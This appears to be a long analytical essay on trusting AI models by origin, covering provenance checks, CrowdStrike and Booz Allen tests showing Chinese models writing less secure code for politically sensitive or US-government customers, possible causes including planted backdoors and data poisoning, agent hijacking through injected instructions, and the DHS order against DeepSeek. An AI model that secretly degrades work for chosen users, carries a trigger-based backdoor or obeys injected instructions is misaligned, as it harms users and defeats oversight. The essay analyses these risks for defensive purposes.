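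| Evidence | What it establishes if it holds up | What a dishonest developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The named publisher released exactly these files | Sign a backdoored model |
| Signed bill of materials | The publisher claimed these ingredients | Leave one out |
| Lineage test | Two models' weights probably share an origin | Disguise the weights, or imitate the other model's answers |
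| Attested training record | A named person or machine vouches for the process and inputs | Poison the inputs, or falsify the record if it controls the machine |
| Verifiable training | The declared data, code and random numbers produce these weights, within the checker's tolerance | Poison the data, or choose the random numbers dishonestly |

Harrow and its customers could rule out a backdoor hidden in the random numbers, like the one Goldwasser and colleagues built, by drawing the numbers from a public source that neither side controls.

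Poisoned data is harder to deal with. Harrow could put a backdoor in its own training data, train on it correctly and pass every check in the table. But verifiable training would force Harrow to leave the poison in a dataset whose digest it had published, and outsiders who could read that dataset could check it again whenever someone discovered a new kind of trigger. If Harrow kept the data private, outsiders would have proof only that the model came from a dataset they had never seen.

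## The CrowdStrike and Booz Allen coding tests and the difference between a backdoor and a bias

Even a complete record of a model's ancestry would not show whether the model serves some users worse than others. Two companies have tested this by asking Chinese models to write the same programs for different customers. In November 2025, CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China. In June 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the customer was a US government agency.

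Fox News notes that Booz Allen's findings have drawn comparisons with sleeper agents. Like a backdoor, the behaviour depends on a condition, but neither company claims to have shown that anyone hid it deliberately.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive customers

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test with 50 programming tasks. Before each task, the researchers told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code, and usually added whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. These details were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers used 121 versions of this instruction and sent every task five times with each, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. Another language model then scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

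When the prompt had no added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 percent. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 percent, which is correct in relative terms but amounts to about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

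Some individual failures were serious. Asked for a payment page for a Tibetan financial institution, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code and used an unsafe method to read customers' data. The result wasn't valid code, though R1 wrote that it followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community that had a sign-up form but never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page. The website it built for a football fan club had milder flaws.

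R1 also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. Sometimes its written reasoning included a remark that the group was sensitive, a decision to focus on the technical side and a detailed plan, but the model then replied only that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any outside filter, so the refusal must come from the weights. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but the name is misleading because nobody can operate the switch. It is a learned refusal, like the ones people remove by abliteration.

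### How many answers the comparison needs

Models give different answers to the same request, so some difference between two sets of answers will appear by chance. The usual aim is to collect enough answers for an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. With a baseline rate $p_1$ and a changed rate $p_2$, the number needed in each condition is roughly

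$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.352}{0.082^2} \approx 410$$

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5 percent and 80 percent. CrowdStrike had 50 × 5 = 250 answers for each wording. At that size, the chance of detecting a true change from 19 to 27.2 percent is a little under 60 percent. The Tibet figure would correspond to 68 vulnerable answers, compared with 47 or 48 if the baseline also came from 250.

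A gap that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, which would be fairly convincing if CrowdStrike had tested only one wording. But it compared 120 wordings with the baseline, so about six would pass a 5 percent test even if none had any effect. The Tibet figure also seems to be the largest increase CrowdStrike found, and the largest of many noisy results usually overstates the true effect. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would raise the required sample to about 1,000 answers per condition.

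CrowdStrike could get that many by combining all the wordings that mention Tibet, and it may have done so to conclude that such mentions had a significant effect. It doesn't publish the combined rates or describe a correction. Five answers to the same task also provide less information than answers to five different tasks, although using the same tasks in every condition removes some of the noise.

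The judge is another source of doubt. A person at CrowdStrike scored 85 of the answers, and the judge identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy. Errors unrelated to the wording would mostly make a real difference look smaller. But code for a Uyghur website often contains the word "Uyghur", and that word might affect the judge's verdict. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) found that wording can strongly affect how models review code. Llama 4 flagged 91 percent of vulnerable C and C++ samples with neutral wording, compared with 54 percent in one test with positive wording. With the positive wording, it also flagged far fewer of the safe samples, so the wording mainly changed how readily it flagged code. To rule out a similar effect, CrowdStrike would need to check the judge's errors separately for sensitive and neutral prompts.

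### Booz Allen's five models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American one. The researchers asked the models to write, check or change code for different kinds of user, including an American defence contractor. They also asked for tools that US agencies might use in work on China, and paired these requests with similar ones about Russia. If a model refused only the request about China, the cause was probably not a general tendency to refuse government or military work.

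| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user | Refusals of US government tasks concerning China |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (China) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 (China) | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | About 0 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (US) | −18% | 2% |

Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five models tested, according to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*. This weakens Booz Allen's summary that Chinese models produced less secure code in general. Claude was the only American model in the test, so the results can't show whether its improvement is typical of American models.

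Overall differences between models also partly reflect ability. CrowdStrike found that newer models and models that reason before answering tended to write safer code, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, estimates that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. Comparing the code one model writes for different users avoids this problem, so the change for a government user is the more interesting result.

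That result is based on only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs reported in Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)*. The researchers did not score the rest for vulnerabilities, mainly because of refusals. If the scored answers were divided evenly, there would be seven or eight for each pairing of the five models with the 27 descriptions of the user. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times but gives no margins of error. An increase of 5 percent could easily be noise. Qwen's 130 percent increase is harder to dismiss, though even a small change produces a large percentage when the starting score is low.

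The appendix lists a Chinese central government agency among the users but gives no vulnerability figure for it, although readers need that comparison most. If Qwen's code got just as bad for that agency, the cause would be something about government customers, such as longer or more complicated programs, rather than hostility to the United States. The longer user descriptions also differ in several ways at once. The American contractor's mentions strict security reviews and official standards, while the neutral engineer's has no security guidance.

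The appendix is also inconsistent about refusals. According to its text, every Chinese model always refused the China version and always accepted the Russia version, but its chart shows refusal rates between 8 and 80 percent. The chart is more believable, and it still shows a large difference between most of the Chinese models and Claude.

Booz Allen states that it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws deliberately, and that the models did not put backdoors in the code. In the webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, one of its researchers compares the models to a builder who leaves no secret gate in a castle wall but uses weaker mortar. But a saboteur could also introduce ordinary flaws deliberately. The insecure code in *Sleeper Agents* had such flaws, so the lack of obvious backdoors in the code Qwen writes doesn't show whether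 Qwen itself has a backdoor.

The firm also has a commercial interest in the results. It does security work for the US government, sells evaluations of AI models, and uses the report to promote its testing and to call for a ban on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. That is a reason for another team to repeat the test and publish the individual scores. It doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the firm did publish Kimi's good result.

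### Three possible causes

One possible cause is that someone planted a backdoor by training the model to write worse code for chosen users. A motive is conceivable, since a government that spies on Uyghur groups would benefit from holes in their websites. But the Tibet result would be a poor backdoor, because most of the code was not vulnerable and any criminal could exploit the holes. The weak effect doesn't rule out a backdoor, though, since later training can leave one working only occasionally.

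CrowdStrike suggests that the behavior is a side effect of censorship training and considers deliberate sabotage unlikely. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Training a model to comply may also teach it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, and the model may then behave badly in other ways when those words appear in a prompt. Researchers call such broad, unintended effects of narrow training "emergent misalignment".

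Behaviour that depends on a condition can arise by accident. For *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1 and two OpenAI models on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. The models seemed well behaved in a standard test but gave more harmful answers when the instructions mentioned coding, although nobody had chosen coding as a trigger. However, this experiment doesn't test CrowdStrike's explanation, in which political training leads to bad code, because it looked at how training on bad code affects a model's answers.

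Booz Allen's webinar describes a simpler way in which political training might harm code. When told that the customer was a US agency, some models wrote 70 to 150 lines of reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed, and then produced worse programs. In an example from the appendix, MiniMax reasoned about a rule against helping with military systems, then wrote the program anyway and included six software packages that didn't exist. That rule concerned weapons in general, so not all of this distraction is about Chinese politics. The explanation is hardest to check for Qwen3-Coder, which had by far the largest change but revealed little of its reasoning.

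The remaining possibility is chance or prompt sensitivity, where small changes in wording alter a model's answers for no political reason. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) summarises several studies that found such effects in programming and security tasks. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested three American models and DeepSeek-V3.2, and found that ordinary-sounding requirements, such as keeping code simple, could make all four write less secure code. DeepSeek's code was secure in 49 percent of cases without these requirements and in 1 to 19 percent with them, depending on the kind of requirement. It was the most vulnerable of the four, but its disadvantage disappeared under the strongest pressure.

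### Tests that could separate them

The three causes predict different results if someone changes the topic, the language or the model.

| What the tester changes | Planted backdoor | Side effect of censorship | Chance or prompt sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| New triggers | Code gets worse for the planter's chosen triggers and close variants, but not for every censored subject | Code gets worse for other censored subjects, probably more for the most sensitive | Chance results disappear on repetition. Harmless details also change the code |
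| Other languages | Depends on the languages used to plant it | The effect is strongest where censorship is strongest | No link with censorship |
| The base model, before fine-tuning | Present only if someone planted it during pre-training | Weak or absent if fine-tuning introduced the censorship | Some sensitivity, with no political pattern |
| Models from other countries | Absent, unless they share weights or poisoned data | Similar effects around subjects their developers trained them to avoid | Similar effects around many subjects |

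Each test could make one explanation less likely, but none is conclusive alone. An attacker could choose a broad trigger, such as every subject that Beijing censors, and the result would look much like a side effect.

CrowdStrike found that several censored subjects triggered effects, which fits the censorship explanation. Qwen's large change for a US government agency fits that explanation less well, because the agency is not itself a censored subject. Kimi K2.5 refused about a third of the tasks concerning China but wrote equally secure code for a US agency. If political training alone damaged code, Kimi's code should probably have shown some damage too.

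Changing the prompt's language would be a good test because censorship varies so much between languages. In a December 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The model was barely censored in Spanish and Arabic. If a model like this wrote worse code for Tibetan customers in Chinese but not in Spanish, that would support the censorship explanation. The tester would have to measure how much the code changes within each language, since a model may program better in one of them. Booz Allen ran its test in Mandarin as well as English but has published only the English results.

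DeepSeek has also published the base model it trained R1 from. A tester would need to write the tasks as text for the model to continue, because a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions well. It would be easier to compare R1 with R1 1776, Perplexity's uncensored version. If R1 writes worse code when the task mentions Tibet and R1 1776 doesn't, censorship looks like a more likely cause, though Perplexity's retraining might also have weakened a backdoor by accident.

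CrowdStrike found the same pattern, often more extreme, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. The original Llama would therefore be another useful comparison. CrowdStrike also tested two unnamed Western models, but reports only their baseline rates and their willingness to write code for Falun Gong, so readers can't tell how much political details affected the security of those models' code.

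Researchers can also look inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that is linked with Chinese government positions. The researchers strengthened or weakened this pattern and examined the models' answers to 30 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square and Taiwan. Someone could weaken the same pattern while R1 writes code for a Tibetan customer. If the code improved, political training would be a likely cause of the lower quality, while no improvement would suggest another cause.

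Any repeat of these tests should use downloaded weights and record the settings, because results from a hosted copy may reflect the host's choices as well as DeepSeek's. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed from those of a comparison group of mostly Western models, but that a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not show this difference.

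On current evidence, censorship training clearly explains many of the refusals, since the models often cite Chinese law or policy when they refuse. It could also reasonably explain R1's insecure code, but this is unproven, and the effect may be smaller than CrowdStrike's headline figure. Qwen's result has no good explanation yet. Neither test gives specific evidence of a planted backdoor.

Which precautions would work for Fellgate depends on the cause. If a model writes worse code for certain customers, Fellgate can leave the customer's identity out of the prompt. It can also run its own tasks with and without a clinic's name, collecting several hundred answers for each version. Neither precaution would do much against a backdoor whose trigger might be a code comment written by an attacker. Either way, Fellgate should review the code for security flaws, because even R1's baseline rate of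 19 percent is too high for software that holds patients' details.

### Weak safeguards, political slant and hijacking

People often cite other findings about Chinese models in the same discussion, including several by CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI was recently renamed CAISSI. In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

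This is a serious weakness, but the user is the one exploiting it, and the danger is mostly to outsiders, as with abliterated models. A July 2026 test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 concerned the same kind of risk. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and that it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test doesn't compare American safeguards with Chinese ones.

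HiddenLayer's early 2025 analysis of DeepSeek-R1 also dealt mainly with weaknesses that a user can see. The company got past the model's safeguards with known jailbreaks and warned that loading the model meant letting Python code from its repository run on the user's machine. An attacker could change that code, but a programmer can read it before running it.

Political slant is a different problem. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party claims as American models did, though the absolute rates were modest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek-V3.1 repeated such claims in 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for American models. Slant could mislead people who use a model to summarise the news, but anyone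 can find it by asking about the subject. Developers outside China also face this charge. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's result alongside the slant of an American model.

Hijacking comes closest to a backdoor in its consequences. CAISI defines it as placing malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a code repository, to make it do something harmful. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

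Hijacking, however, only requires getting the model to follow instructions it should ignore. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no secret trigger and no access to the training data or weights. Testers can therefore try known attacks on any model and compare the results, and developers can train their models to resist them. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that no publicly available attack succeeded in hijacking Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and judged it probably more resistant than other open-weight models. Not all Chinese models, then, are easy to hijack.

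A dishonest developer could deliberately leave its model easy to hijack, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from carelessness. But any criminal could exploit the same weakness by sending an email, and customers could discover the weakness with an ordinary security test.

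## The United States order against DeepSeek and distrust based on country of origin

Neither coding test established that anyone had planted a backdoor in a Chinese model, but a government choosing software can't always wait for such proof. It may instead consider who made the model and which state has power over the maker. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did so in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, which required civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the order is dated 24 July 2026, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published notice of it only on 20 October, under docket DHS-2026-0628.

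### What the order requires

The legal basis is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to a federal rule on GovInfo, the act created a council of officials from departments including Justice, Defense and Commerce, which can recommend keeping a supplier out of government systems. The DHS secretary then decides for civilian agencies. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to a 2017 directive against the antivirus company Kaspersky. The first order under the act, in September 2025, was against a Swiss company, so the power isn't limited to Chinese suppliers. A supplier has 30 days to respond to a recommendation and can later appeal to a federal court. The council doesn't publish its recommendations, so outsiders can read the order but may not see the evidence behind it.

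Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from everything they buy, including through approved-product lists and online marketplaces. They must also remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

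The DHS order does not cover national security systems, but the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that those orders give no reasons, and that the civilian DHS order is broader because it includes products developed with DeepSeek.

An agency could ask for an exception, more time, or a waiver of part of the order. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), a request had to include the product's name, the reason for keeping it and the steps the agency would take to reduce the risk. The deadline was 60 days after DHS issued the order, which was 22 September counting from 24 July. The Federal Register notice appeared four weeks after that. Agencies presumably knew about the order before the deadline, but a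 supplier that first learned of it from the notice was too late to ask its agency to apply.

According to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), contractors with the relevant clause in a civilian contract must also make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they supplied a covered product or used one while doing the work. The inquiry includes anything from a subcontractor. If they find such a product, they have three business days to report it.

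The order probably changed little for DeepSeek's chat app. The Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency had begun blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Texas, New York, Virginia and Tennessee restricted it in state government. Few officials seem to have wanted to use it. The Department of Agriculture told FedScoop in June 2025 that it had recorded one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January, according to *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it’s happened*. The larger change is the duty to find DeepSeek inside other companies' products, which can't be done by blocking a website.

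### Grounds about the service and grounds about the weights

DHS says DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", but many of its reasons concern the company's app and servers. The table sorts the reasons by whether they would still apply to an agency that ran downloaded weights on its own machine.

| Ground in the order | DeepSeek's own app or service | Weights on an agency's machine |
|---|---|---|
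| Its servers are in China, where the state has wide legal access to companies' systems | Applies | Doesn't apply to the agency's data, which never reaches those servers |
| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal data and may let it track the user | Applies | Doesn't apply, since there is no account |
| Prompts may carry sensitive information to China | Applies | Applies only if something sends the prompts out |
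| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | Applies to the app | Doesn't apply |
| The models may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Applies | Applies |

The notice, as quoted in Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026), limits the point about accounts to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models". South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries also blocked DeepSeek over data collection and possible leaks, in February 2025. Those risks are good reasons for a government to avoid the service, but they have little to do with backdoors.

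The fifth ground comes closest to a claim about a pre-release backdoor, but the published support for it is weak. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* quotes the notice's warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The notice then cites flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app as evidence. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* attributes those findings to the security company NowSecure. The flaws are evidence about the people who wrote the app, not about what DeepSeek's weights do when someone else's software runs them.

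DHS could have made a better case against the weights by citing the government's own tests, in which CAISI had found DeepSeek's models unusually easy to jailbreak and hijack. That finding would have justified keeping the models out of agents that read email, without suggesting sabotage.

The sixth ground appears in MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. It is true of every language model, though political slant may make it more serious in DeepSeek's case. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* likewise notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models.

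The remaining grounds, Chinese law and servers in China, also apply to Moonshot's and Alibaba's hosted services, yet the order names only DeepSeek. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Moonshot's Kimi would comply with the order while keeping most of the risks that DHS describes. DHS may have started with the best-known company, but naming only one makes the order hard to read as a considered judgement about origin.

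### Whether the order reaches a derivative run in the United States

Suppose an American company further trains DeepSeek's weights and runs the result in Virginia for a federal agency. No prompt goes to China, and DeepSeek doesn't know the agency is using the model. The removal clause would probably still apply, because the company is a third party that developed its product from DeepSeek's model.

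The order's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers agencies that run the public weights on their own servers. Tamindir's *DeepSeek, ABD Devlet Kurumlarında Yasaklandı* (2026) observes that the order doesn't mention these agencies separately. It reports that the technology publication The Register and Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the general wording as covering DeepSeek models hosted in the United States. Moussouris considers this excessive because hosting the model locally removes most of the data risks connected with servers in China.

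"Implementations" is also an odd word for a model, since it could mean the weights, a running copy, or DeepSeek's paid API. The Register could not tell whether the clause covered the API or every program written with a DeepSeek model's help. The clause would have roughly the following effects under the likeliest readings.

| What the agency uses | Does the removal clause reach it? |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own weights on the agency's server | Probably, as a DeepSeek product |
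| R1 1776 or MAI-DS-R1 | Probably, as a third party's product developed from DeepSeek's weights |
| A service that passes some requests to a DeepSeek model | Probably, though the agency may not know that it does |
| An American model trained partly on R1's answers | Unclear |
| An ordinary program that a DeepSeek model helped to write | Unclear. The words could include it, although it contains no model |
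| Composer 2, made from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | No, unless it also uses something from DeepSeek |

The second row is partly defensible, because a derivative can inherit a backdoor from its parent model. If DHS feared compromised weights, it would make little sense to ban DeepSeek's copy and allow Perplexity's. So the broadest part of the order makes most sense as a precaution against backdoors and least sense as protection for data, even though DHS offers the least evidence for the backdoor risk and the most for the data risk.

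The fifth row could cause trouble for a small supplier. Suppose a federal clinic buys Fellgate's booking software, and one of Fellgate's programmers once used a DeepSeek model to write the page that sends reminders. Under the widest reading, Fellgate would have to report the page within three business days of finding out, and the clinic would have to remove the software or obtain an exception. A security review of the page would protect patients better, since insecure code is dangerous whichever model wrote it. Fellgate may also be unable to find out whether a DeepSeek model wrote the page, because few programmers record which model suggested which line.

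Gabrielle Hempel of the security company Exabeam says in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that the challenge will be to make such rules clear and technically enforceable. Agencies will mostly depend on what suppliers tell them, and a supplier may not name the model it started from, as happened at the launch of Composer 2.

### The House committees' report

A month after the notice appeared, two committees of the House of Representatives proposed going much further in a joint report dated 20 November 2026. The report followed a seven-month investigation of Chinese open-weight models in American business. The committees asked three companies for documents and briefings. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of the answers, Airbnb had put Alibaba's models into its customer support, DoorDash had approved and deployed several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which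 owns Cursor, had built its main model from one of Moonshot's.

The report did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information, so the public case rests on harm that might happen. This doesn't prove safety, because a well-made backdoor could escape the companies' evaluations, and the contents page lists a classified annex. But the committees had seven months, access to company records and classified briefings, and a strong interest in finding an example.

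The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee found that Chinese models were already common in the American economy and hard to trace. Companies chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and the committees conceded that the United States had no open-weight alternative competitive on both price and performance. They also accused Chinese developers of copying abilities from American models and described the release of free weights as a state strategy to make other countries dependent. Finally, they found that the models' behaviour might differ in ways that ordinary evaluations would miss.

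Only that last finding is mainly about hidden behaviour. The accusation of copying, which US security agencies had also made in September against six Chinese developers, concerns harm to American AI companies. Alibaba may have trained a model on answers from another company's model, but that does not make Airbnb's customers less safe. A government may have good reason to punish the copying, but a ban for that purpose is a trade sanction, and it would be just as justified if no model had hidden behaviour.

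The committees' warning from South Korea concerns another danger, that of an attacker using the model. They report that in late September and early October, an attacker used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several banks and other financial institutions there. Banning DeepSeek from the banks' own computers would not have stopped the attacker from using it, just as Fellgate can't protect its clinics from an abliterated model by refusing to download one.

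The committees' 12 recommendations include prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water, and stopping federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The committees also want an American open-weight programme, a standard for identifying where models come from, and an independent board to investigate serious AI incidents. The standard and the board would be useful whichever country a model came from. An American programme might reduce demand for Chinese models more than a ban would, because it would give companies an alternative.

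A law passed in December 2025 already restricts DeepSeek in intelligence and national security systems, according to Tamindir. A wider proposal, the No Adversarial AI Act, was introduced in Congress in June 2025 but has not become law. It would create a register of AI systems from countries the government classes as foreign adversaries, and a procedure for removing systems from the register. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar said the act would, "if passed", ban all such models from federal systems. This would prevent agencies from replacing DeepSeek with Kimi, another Chinese model, as they can now.

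### Why origin may still matter

An agency doesn't need proof of a backdoor to prefer another supplier. It may reasonably avoid one that could be influenced by a government it distrusts, even if all of that supplier's products so far have been sound.

The concern begins with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. There is no public evidence that officials have used it to make an AI company plant a backdoor, but they might not need the company's cooperation. DHS mentions the state's access to private companies' infrastructure as a danger to data on DeepSeek's servers, and the same access could extend to the machines that train the models. An intelligence officer with that access could add a few hundred documents to the training data without telling the managers. This is a better argument for distrusting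 the weights than the one DHS drew from the iPhone app.

Motive also matters, because a government that wants to spy on another government doesn't lose customers if researchers discover a backdoor, and it may think the access is worth the risk to one company. American agencies are obvious targets. If DeepSeek's staff did plant a backdoor, an American court would also find it much harder to question or punish them than employees of a company in California.

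Weak detection makes these suspicions more important. Suppose a scanner catches a proportion $d$ of the backdoors that a particular attacker might use and wrongly flags a proportion $f$ of clean models. After a clean scan, the odds that the model has a backdoor $B$ are

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{clean scan})}{P(\text{no } B \mid \text{clean scan})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(\text{no } B)} \times \frac{1-d}{1-f}$$

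With the earlier invented rates of 90 percent for $d$ and 1 percent for $f$, a clean result cuts the odds of a backdoor to about a tenth of what they were. If a skilled attacker has tested the backdoor against the scanner and $d$ is only 10 percent, the odds fall by about 9 percent. The agency's suspicion, including the part based on the developer's origin, then stays about the same. Nobody knows how much more likely a backdoor is in a Chinese model than in an American one. If both risks are tiny, even a large ratio between them might not matter much to a booking company, but it could matter to a tax authority.

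The committees also argue for acting early, citing Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that their equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. An early ban would have been much cheaper. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security if doing so lowers the initial cost.

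The comparison fits the economics better than the technology. A supplier of network equipment usually keeps sending updates, which give it access to the equipment for years after the sale. A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, so DeepSeek has no such access unless the weights already contain a backdoor. Models should also be easier to replace than equipment on rural phone masts. The committees say that replacing models can take months, whereas removing the older equipment took years. They are right, however, that models are harder to find than equipment that stays where the carrier installed it, because a model may pass through three companies and end up with a new name.

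### Where the argument from origin stops working

The data risks largely disappear when an agency runs the weights itself. A backdoored agent could still send files out, but the agency should limit the connections and passwords available to any agent, including an American one. In the order, DHS encourages agencies to monitor traffic and log unusual activity, but only until they have removed DeepSeek.

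Knowing a model's country of origin also doesn't help identify altered copies, since a stranger in any country can alter an American model. Even if Fellgate allowed only American models, it could still download the fake OpenAI release, which was presented as coming from an American company.

Honest developers in any country can fall victim to poisoned web pages or a corrupt employee. If buyers treat American origin as proof that a model is safe, they may stop asking how the developer protected its training data, which would leave them more exposed to both threats.

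A model's origin is often hard to identify. The smaller DeepSeek model based on Meta's Llama began in California and acquired some of its behaviour through later training in China. Perplexity did the reverse with R1 1776, training a Chinese model further in the United States. A rule based on ancestry would probably cover both models, while one based on the company's address would cover only the first. An agency could not learn from either rule whether the later training had added or removed anything dangerous.

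Bans can also make security work harder. Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July 2026 break-in. An investigator has to show the model attack code and perhaps leaked passwords. A hosted service might refuse to read the code, and its owner would receive the passwords, but a company can run open weights on a machine it controls. Zhipu is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies it names. Under a blanket ban on Chinese models, a federal team in the same emergency would have to find another open-weight model or ask for permission first.

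Researchers also need the models to look for backdoors. FedScoop noted in 2025 that the need for research exceptions complicated the push for a ban. A government that distrusts DeepSeek has an especially strong reason to keep a few copies on isolated machines for specialists to examine.

I think this leaves a reasonable case for keeping Chinese models out of sensitive government work, where attackers have a strong motive and agencies can afford the alternatives. The case is much weaker for a firm summarising customers' feedback on a machine with no network connection. For most companies in between, the model's permissions matter more than its origin. A rule that applies to every supplier, wherever it is based, can cover part of the risk. For example, the US General Services Administration now forbids contractors to train language models on government data, sell the data or use it for advertising.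 That rule took effect on 19 October, the day DHS made its order public.

### Distrust in the other direction

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, responded to the order by saying that China opposes the "over-generalization of national security". But Beijing treats American technology much as Washington treats DeepSeek. Under rules in force since August 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register the algorithm. The rules apply to domestic companies too, and much of the purpose is political control, but they also let officials keep out a foreign model without showing that it contains anything harmful.

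A Chinese warning about Nvidia's chips resembled the American argument even more closely. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a processor the company had designed for the Chinese market. It cited calls in the US Congress for tracking features in exported chips, as well as claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. As with DeepSeek's weights, the published case relied on what a foreign government might demand of a company, and the regulator didn't demonstrate a backdoor.

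Each government can reasonably distrust the other country's models even if neither company has done anything wrong. The case for distrust depends on whether the developer's government has power over the developer and a reason to act against the user. A Chinese ministry and an American agency will therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. A company in Brazil or Indonesia may have some reason to distrust models from both countries.

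### Sabotage and being cut off

Many countries also worry that a foreign supplier will cut off their access. In June 2026, the US government suspended access to Anthropic models, which caused concern abroad. A foreign company that had built its products on Claude could lose the model because of a US government decision, even if it did not suspect any hidden behaviour in the model.

This fear and the fear of sabotage require different precautions, and open weights affect the two fears differently, but politicians often group them under "dependence".

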